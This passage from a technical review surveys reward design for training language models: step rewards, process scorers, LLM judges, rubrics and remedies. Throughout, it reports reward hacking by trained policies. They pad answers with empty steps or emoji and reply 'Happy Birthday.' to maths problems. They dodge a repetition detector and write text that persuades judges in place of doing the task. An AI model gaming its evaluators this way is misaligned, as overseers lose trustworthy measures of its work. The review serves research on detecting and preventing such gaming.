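The total reward is the best log-likelihood reached minus the starting one. In the alternating sequence above, the first step earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Ten steps that each gain 0.1 earn 1.0 in total, the same as one step that gains 1.0. In the four-line homesickness plan, the step that returned from the sailor to the student had a signed score of 0.128. It earns only 0.087 under MIG, because the first 0.041 recovers what the detour had lost.

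Rewarding only new records still leaves some incentive to write more. Wang and colleagues point out that a longer solution has more chances to set a record, through either useful reasoning or noise in the scores. If the log-likelihood only fluctuates around its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total reward averages about 0.06 for five steps and about 0.09 for twenty.

Two of Wang and colleagues' examples show that writing more steps can help or hurt. On a problem with two nested calculations, the MIG-trained model wrote 20 steps and got the right answer, while the model trained on outcomes wrote 7 and failed. On a simpler algebra problem, the MIG-trained model wrote 19 steps and made an arithmetic error, while the other model wrote 5 and got it right.

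### What the results say about MIG

Wang and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters separately on each of four text datasets. The comparison model received rewards for a correct final answer and for correct formatting. These are the accuracies in per cent, each from a single run:

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward | Full MIG method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
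| MATH (competition mathematics) | 56.0 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| TAL-SCQ5K, Chinese | 49.0 | 53.0 | 64.0 |
| TAL-SCQ5K, English | 64.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

The full method was better by 2.2 to 11.0 points, and by 6 to 9 points on four datasets with images. The extra calculations lengthened each update by about 7%. In a test of transfer to other benchmarks, a larger, seven-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5% on text with the full method and 70.8% with the outcome reward.

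These are the most favourable 2026 results for step rewards discussed here, but they don't isolate the effect of the step rewards, because the full method also includes the outcome reward and some direct training on correct solutions. With both removed, the smaller model's average on text was slightly lower than with the outcome reward alone. With images, it was 52.1%, compared with 54.2% for the outcome reward alone. With only the direct training removed, the model's average on text was a point higher than with the outcome reward alone, but its average with images was still lower, at 53.0%.

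The largest gains may also be less certain than they look. All six TAL-SCQ5K scores are whole numbers, which suggests that the test sets had only about 100 questions. If so, an 11-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors.

MIG credits individual steps less than its name suggests. All responses to a prompt start from the same $\ell_0$, because the policy hasn't written anything yet. The algorithm turns each response's total gain into a group-relative advantage, and subtracting the group's mean cancels $\ell_0$. The resulting advantage depends only on how the best log-likelihood a response reached compares with those of the other responses, and it is the same for every reasoning token in the response.

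Take four responses to the problem about Camden's dogs, all starting at −3.0:

| Response | Log-likelihood after each step | Final answer | MIG total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5, −0.4 | right | 2.6 | +0.76 |
| B | −0.3, −2.0 | wrong | 2.7 | +0.87 |
| C | −2.0, −1.1 | right | 1.9 | 0.00 |
| D | −3.2, −2.6 | wrong | 0.4 | −1.63 |

Response B gets the highest advantage although its second step contains an error that led to a wrong answer. That step is reinforced as much as the good first step, because the steps only determine where the program measures the likelihood. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage covers all the reasoning tokens and that a wrong response can have a positive advantage. They rely on the separate outcome reward to correct such cases.

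Within a group, the only difference between MIG and the likelihood reward computed at the end of the reasoning is that MIG uses the highest value instead of the last. Even without the outcome reward, MIG scored 2.5 points higher on text, which Wang and colleagues attribute to crediting steps. The gap could equally come from using the highest value, or from the formatting reward, which only the MIG run had.

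The outcome reward also has 100 times the weight of the step signal in the full objective (1 against 0.01), even though normalisation has already given both the same spread. Wang and colleagues chose the weights by watching the size of the updates. Where both signals vary, the step signal can probably adjust the result only slightly. It may be most useful when all eight responses in a group are wrong, because the outcome reward then provides no training signal while the likelihoods still differ.

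One measurement supports counting only rises to a new high instead of adding up all the rises. Wang and colleagues compared several totals with estimates of how likely each of 84 solutions to school mathematics problems was to succeed. The rank correlation was 0.67 for both the MIG total and the difference between the last and first log-likelihoods, but 0.41 for a sum of clipped changes, which presumably leaves out the negative ones. The model had not been trained to increase any of these totals, so the clipped sum was a poor guide even before training could make it worse.

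### Step scorers and empty steps

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each reasoning step, usually for correctness. Unlike a likelihood reward, it doesn't need a reference answer during training, but the policy can exploit its mistakes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented this exploitation in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. They rewarded the policy for a correct final answer and added the process reward model's scores for all the steps.

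The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji, but each still scored about 0.12 to 0.20. All the scores in the response summed to a return of 146.42. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would have earned more.

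These positive scores may result from how Gao and colleagues labelled the scorer's training data. They had a model complete each partial solution eight times and counted a step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. An empty step after sound reasoning rarely prevents a model from reaching that answer, so this procedure would often label such a step correct.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by hand-editing a model's answer to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. They either added steps such as "Step done." or repeated a middle step several times. Both changes raised the total reward, even after a fixed penalty was subtracted for each step. When they repeated the last sentence enough times, the padded answer scored higher than the original whether they subtracted the fixed penalty or divided the reward by the number of steps.

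### Clipping and taking differences

Gao and colleagues propose two corrections. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and replaces positive results with zero, so the reward is $\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step receives none because the reward for the final answer covers it. With $\eta = 0.7$, a four-step solution might look like this:

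| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Delta, summed from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 | |

Clip gives good steps a reward of zero and bad steps a negative reward. Ten empty steps with scores of 0.12 would lower the total by 5.8. Under Delta, the sum telescopes to the score of the first step, however many steps follow. The last column gives the return that the algorithm uses to update each step. This return equals the step's own score, so later padding can't increase the credit of earlier steps. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it can still change which policy is best, because the policy writes the first step and can make it score well.

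These are the accuracies on MATH in per cent, when the model always chose its most probable token and when it sampled tokens at random:

| Reward | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right final answer | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
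| Plus normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training with raw step scores cut the model's accuracy far below its starting level within one pass through the data. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse. Adding step scores with both corrections to the final-answer reward helped a little. Across six models, it raised MATH accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points under sampling, but the change ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models chose their most probable tokens. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from the final-answer reward.

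*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both techniques as protection against repetition and excessive length. It also describes a length penalty for individual steps that uses a separately trained estimate of the scorer's bias.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

If one wrong step can ruin a solution, the lowest step score may be a better guide to its quality than the sum of the scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Stop Summation*, in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0.

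Suppose a process reward model gives four steps scores of 0.6, 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3:

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, step 1 gets a positive return even though the solution contains a serious error. Two more harmless steps with scores of 0.4 each would raise the total from 0.6 to 1.4 but leave the minimum at −0.8. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others. The rest of the training code can then add up the results as usual.

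Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a human-labelled mathematics dataset, and used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. In one example from training, summing favoured the opening steps, which discussed how to approach the problem, over the steps that tried to solve it. Qwen learned to write only the opening steps. By update 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

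With the minimum, training stayed stable for the first 200 updates. These are the averages in per cent for three models, using the best checkpoint from each run:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Right final answer | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, with answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

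This is the strongest of these results for learned step scores. The learned scores matched the final-answer reward without using any reference answers during reinforcement learning, and runs that used them reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many updates. Adding checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems gave the best average for every model.

However, the 53.3% average depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23. Accuracy there was 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with the final-answer reward, a gap that accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between the two averages. The combined reward's leads for the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, depend much less on AMC23.

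Taking the minimum of the step scores delays gaming but does not prevent it. In a training run without checked answers, accuracy fell sharply after about 270 updates while the step reward kept rising. The policy had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their scorer reads from left to right, so its score for such a line cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. Taking the minimum probably adds to the incentive to give such short answers, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

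The baseline that the algorithm subtracts can also create a bias. When Cheng and colleagues used the average reward per step in the other responses as the baseline, responses with many steps had more subtracted than those with few. The policy eventually wrote its whole solution as one very long step, which left the scorer with no individual steps to assess.

Checking the final answer didn't prevent collapse either. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the step scores, long, repetitive responses with correct final answers first appeared at update 361. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed by update 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

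### Why step scorers work better for choosing than for training

The same scorers are often useful when they only choose among finished responses. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on 1,024 answers that another model gave to each MATH problem. The answer their scorer preferred was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 77.5% on text benchmarks when a process reward model picked the best of 16 answers, while the MIG-trained model averaged 73.5% with one answer per question.

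Selecting answers with a scorer is easier than training on its scores because the model that writes the answers hasn't learned from the scorer. Its answers contain few empty steps or birthday greetings, so the scorer's errors on such text rarely matter. Training makes the model produce more of any text that the scorer overrates.

DeepSeek-AI reached a similar conclusion when it developed DeepSeek-R1 and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training.

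PURE weakens the last objection for mathematics, where a few hundred checked answers kept the step scores useful for longer. The other two objections are stronger for stories. A paragraph that seems slow may set up the ending, so an annotator can't judge it reliably before the story is finished. A story also has no final answer for a program to check against.

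## How language-model judges score responses, and where they err

A language-model judge takes the place of a reader for tasks such as story writing, where a reader can tell whether a response is good but a program can't check it. The judge receives the prompt, the response and instructions about what to value, and the training program turns its verdict into a reward. Some judges write their verdict in words, while reward models output a number directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge" for both kinds, and the two have many of the same faults.

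### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest judge gives each response a single score. Liu and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce many ties, and four stories that all score 7 teach the policy nothing. They therefore used the probability $p(x)$ that the judge assigns to each possible score $x$:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x \, p(x)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 6, 7 and 8, the reward is 7.2. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 6.8, although 7 is the most likely score in both cases.

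A judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one. Each response's reward is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats, as in OPERA's ranking, except that a judge makes the comparisons. The average reward in a group is always 0.5 regardless of how good the responses are, so it can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o. Comparisons also require more computation, because eight responses form 28 pairs but need only eight single scores. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with single scores.

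A *rubric* splits the verdict into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge decides whether the response satisfies each criterion, and the reward is the satisfied share of the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

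Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, a rubric for the homesickness prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Sailor's story | Story about the bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesickness drives the plot (essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| A concrete detail conveys the longing (important) | 0.7 | yes | yes |
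| The ending changes the character's situation (important) | 0.7 | no | yes |
| The story has a title (optional) | 0.3 | yes | no |
| The story avoids explaining its own moral (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 2.9 / 3.6 = 0.81 | 2.4 / 3.6 = 0.67 |

Adding a title to the second story would raise its reward by 0.08. A dull story could satisfy all five criteria and earn the full reward of 1. Gunjal and colleagues tested a second version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights.

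Finally, a judge can reason before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues trained such judges in two stages. The judge first learned to imitate the written reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for coming close to that model's score $s$ with its own score $\hat s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that gives a response 5 where the larger model gave it 7 earns 0.95. Reasoning makes judging slow. The most thorough eight-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per response, and Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the policy.

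### Order, length and style

A judge that compares two responses may favour one because of its position. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. If the judge gives the sailor's story a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the story's score is 0.60. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position but requires twice as many calls to the judge.

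Length is harder to correct for. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on explanations and general instructions with several different scorers. One was GRM-llama-3B, a reward model with three billion parameters. Another was PrefBERT, a much smaller scorer of their own. GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5, as did four of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which response:

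| Model | Words per response | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 220 | 4.13 | 3.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| The same, trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| The same, trained with GRM-llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 rated the two trained models equally, but the human raters put the long-winded one well below the untrained model. Listing conciseness among the criteria in GPT-4's instructions wasn't enough to prevent this disagreement. The human ratings cover only 150 prompts, while GPT-4 rated the whole test set. The human average for PrefBERT must also contain an error, because it is lower than the averages reported for each of the three datasets that make it up (3.5 to 3.6). Neither problem is likely to explain the 0.81-point gap between the human ratings of the two trained models.

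Training also raised the share of responses with structured formatting, from 29% to 81% with PrefBERT and to 67% with GRM-llama-3B. The human raters often found these responses easier to read, so a judge isn't always wrong to reward formatting, but it would be wrong to reward headings and bullet points in a short story. Style may also affect how a judge scores its own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and training data as two ways to reduce judges' preference for their own answers to open-ended prompts.

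### A preference for familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured judges' preference for their own responses against human choices. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people chose between two models' responses, and selected pairs that included a response from the judge model. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 as judge chose the same response in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other model's response, GPT-4 chose the same response in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. Their measure of self-preference is the difference between these rates, 0.520, where 0 would mean no bias.

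That figure may overstate the bias somewhat. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so even a few careless human votes could make up a noticeable part of the 278 cases in which it lost. Not every judge showed the bias. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b clearly favored their own responses, but most of the other five judges scored close to zero, and three slightly undervalued their own.

The judges weren't told which responses were theirs. Wataoka and colleagues suspected that perplexity was influencing the judges' choices, since a model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text. They computed each response's perplexity under the judge, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Most judges chose the more predictable response more often than people did. For most of them, the pattern was about the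 same whether or not they had written one of the responses. Perplexity also affected the choices of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more than it affected people's, although those models had written none of the responses.

A judge can therefore bring back part of the likelihood reward it was supposed to replace. Suppose two versions of the homesickness story are equally good, but one uses stock phrases and the other fresh ones. If the judge scores the stock version 7.2 and the fresh version 7.0, every update pushes the policy towards stock phrases. When the stories in a group are about equally good, the policy can end up learning mainly from this preference.

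A judge that favours predictable text is less flawed than a reward based only on likelihood. The dialogues contained ordinary chatbot responses, and a judge that favours familiar phrasing can still detect that a response repeats one sentence fifty times. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the evidence for the link to perplexity comes from weaker models. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect may differ in size in current ones. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which a text is unusually predictable, but they didn't test this.

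### Training against one judge and scoring with another

Like a step scorer, a judge can be accurate on the responses that models normally write and much less accurate on responses from a policy trained to maximise its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one reward model as the "gold" standard, used its preferences to train other reward models, and trained policies to score highly on those. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation raised the score from the training reward model but lowered the gold score.

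More recent experiments use language models both to supply the training reward and, as stronger judges, to check the results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The reward came from either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

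Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority about a criterion. During training, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Newly credited criteria are those the judge had started to credit since the previous check, 25 updates earlier. If a judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects six, that share is 60%.

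| Training judge | Domain | Agreement before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because agreement is measured over all criteria, while the newly credited criteria will include an unusually high share of the judge's mistakes. The rise during training is better evidence. As the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a growing share of its apparent progress came from responses that the judge misread. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge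 peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why a judge wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the response satisfied only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35%, the judge assumed something the response never stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. For the homesickness story, a criterion might require that the watch show the time at home and that the student reset it in the last scene. A judge would make the first kind of error if it gave credit when the watch showed the time at home but the student never reset it. Both training judges made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but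 the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors.

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how little the agreement measured before training can reveal. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, and trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 updates. Agreement with the stronger judge is given by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

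| Training judge | Agreement before policy training | Policy's score from the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.82 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric | 89.72 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, learned to reason from the stronger judge | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, learned to reason from the stronger judge | 89.34 | Kept rising |

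The third and fourth judges had almost identical agreement, but training against them led to opposite results. A larger judge without reasoning only delayed the fall, and adding a drift penalty didn't prevent it.

The rising scores were misleading. When Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from the highest-scoring policy, they found that it no longer fulfilled requests and instead wrote text that persuaded judges to score it highly. The text also received high scores from a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares responses, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policy had started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far weaker model than Gemini 2.5.

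A high score from a stronger judge is therefore not enough to rule out reward hacking. The reasoning judges may have appeared to work better partly because they had learned the stronger judge's errors along with its reasoning, so both overrated the same responses. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer. Judges from several developers, like those on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, should share fewer errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they may still share some. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 updates with two judges from different model families, on prompts outside the training domain, and likewise cautions that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth.

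Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by deliberately adding known biases to a judge. Because they know what the policy can exploit, they can identify when it starts to do so. However, an added bias may be simpler than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

### When the rubric leaves things out

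A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings from 1 to 7 without the rubric changed as follows:

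| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The policy had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or content it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that belong in an answer about a disease but would struggle to list every false or irrelevant statement an answer might include.

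No people took part in this comparison. However, judges often favour long answers, and the trained policy's answers were longer, so the judges' preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline is a correlation. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with gpt-oss-120b, a better judge, lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31.

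### Rubrics written for each prompt

Despite these failures, a detailed rubric can be a better reward than a plain score. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Single score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
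| Rubric written by a physician | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics helped every judge they tried, and helped small judges most. Much of the gain seems to come from the reference answer, since plain scoring with a reference answer does almost as well as a rubric written without one. The criteria also have to suit the prompt, as using one fixed list for all prompts did worse in their tests. This may also explain the weak results of the rubric reward that Jiang and colleagues compared with OPERA.

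HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, so it favors a policy trained on rubrics, much as Yoon and colleagues' evaluation favored their judge bonus. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the main evaluation, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found that policies easily exploit this model. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides a more independent test. On it, the rubric-trained model's accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the model trained on the plain score.

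The score was 37.2% with or without rubric criteria that describe pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies gained reward through such mistakes, which the rubrics didn't cover.

Two later methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at every update, so the rubric keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training. Dropping criteria can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, and repairs made before training can only address faults that have already been found.

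### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

*RLAC* (2025) replaces the fixed list with a search for the weakest point. A response should satisfy every relevant criterion, so its reward can be the lowest result among them:

$$r = \min_{c} R(x, y, c)$$

Here $R(x, y, c)$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise. Checking every criterion would take too long, so a language model called the critic names one that the response probably fails, and an outside validator checks only that one. If the critic flags a false date in a biography and the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the policy, the model that wrote the response, earns 0. If the date is correct, the critic earns 0 and the policy earns 1. Both models learn from the results, so the critic has to keep finding new faults as the policy improves.

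Training with this method raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, with Wikipedia as the validator's source. Checking every fact raised it to 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. Training with a fixed reward model raised it to only 72.3%.

Tests with the smaller Qwen3-4B show which parts matter:

| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
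|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Critic kept fixed | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic retrained with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The policy achieved the highest share with the fixed critic by stating fewer facts, whereas with the retrained critic it stated more correct facts than before training. On programming problems, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. Retraining a judge can therefore keep it useful for longer, but only if something reliable corrects it. When random labels replaced the validator, the policy became slightly worse than before training.

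*RLAC* proposes applying its method to stories in the future. A critic could easily flag a story's ending as unearned, but no encyclopedia or test program can confirm that judgment. If a second language model acts as validator, training then rewards outputs that suit that model's biases.

### Bounded rewards and several judges

Another remedy leaves the judge alone and limits how much a policy can gain from a very high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, noticed that policies often began to exploit a reward model once its score passed a certain level, about 6 in one setting. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), subtracts the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference response and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1:

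$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

A response that scores the same as the reference receives a reward of 0.50. One that scores 2 higher receives 0.88, and one that scores 4 higher receives 0.98. The policy therefore gains much more from overtaking the reference than from raising an already high score further.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other remedies on Gemma2-2B, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge how often the trained model's responses beat those from before reinforcement learning. Five of the seven failed to stop reward hacking, including clipping the scores and separating the reward for length from the reward for quality. The other two worked for one pass through the data but held up less well than PAR over two passes. One rescaled scores by their lowest and highest values, and the other merged several reward models into one.

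Bounding the reward doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so a judge that scores padded answers higher will still do so. The results also depend on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network learns to predict the reward, and large rewards make that prediction unstable. GRPO has no such network, and it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would undo much of the bounding, as it can with the tanh cap on OPERA's reflection count.

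Developers can combine several judges by merging reward models, as in Fu and colleagues' comparison, or by averaging their scores. Averaging reduces how much a policy gains from a fault that only one judge has. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the title of a 2023 paper that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. If every judge prefers long answers, averaging their scores does not remove that preference.

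### A small scorer trained on ratings

PrefBERT, the scorer that Li and colleagues developed, has 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and the policy's response and predicts a quality rating, which it converts to a number between 0 and 1. It was trained on 19,000 examples with ratings from 1 to 5 that the paper describes as human. Human raters gave at least 4 out of 5 to 51% of the responses from the model trained with PrefBERT, compared with 38% before training. Training with GRM-llama-3B, which has twenty times as many parameters as PrefBERT, lowered the share to 32%. Rewards based on word overlap or similarity of meaning with the reference raised it only to about 42%.

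These results are stronger evidence than most because people rated the responses, although the raters were also authors. For stories, the scorer is still limited because, like OPERA, it depends on a reference answer. It also stays fixed during training, so a policy could learn to mislead it. Training lasted only one pass through the data, which may have been too short to show this problem, since Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 to 1,000 updates to reach their most effective way of misleading a judge.

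### Stopping in time

If a developer can't repair the judge, it helps to know when to stop training, but the judge's own score doesn't indicate when. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that score was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

The policy's log-likelihoods gave a better signal. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts, with the rubric included in its input. It then computes each response's average log-likelihood per token twice, first given the prompt and rubric and then given the prompt alone. If these are −0.60 and −0.75, the gap (the second minus the first) is −0.15. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

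In all four runs, this gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Training doesn't reward the policy for closing the gap, so it doesn't directly push the policy to inflate this measure, as it would with a likelihood reward. But both the gap and the panel's score depend on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, both kept improving almost to the end, although the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

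## LMGT: a language model that adds reward at every step

Most of the judges described so far score a finished response. A language model can also score each action as soon as the policy takes it, and the training program can add that score to the task's own reward. *LMGT* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Knowledge-Based Systems*) applies this method to games, simulated machines and recommendations.

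LMGT stands for Language Model Guided Trade-offs, referring to the trade-off between exploration (trying actions whose results are uncertain) and exploitation (repeating actions that have worked). A policy that starts with no knowledge may need thousands of attempts to find an action that earns any reward. A language model given the rules of a game, or a wiki page about it, could rule out many of those attempts in advance.

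### How the reward is computed

Each step of training works like this:

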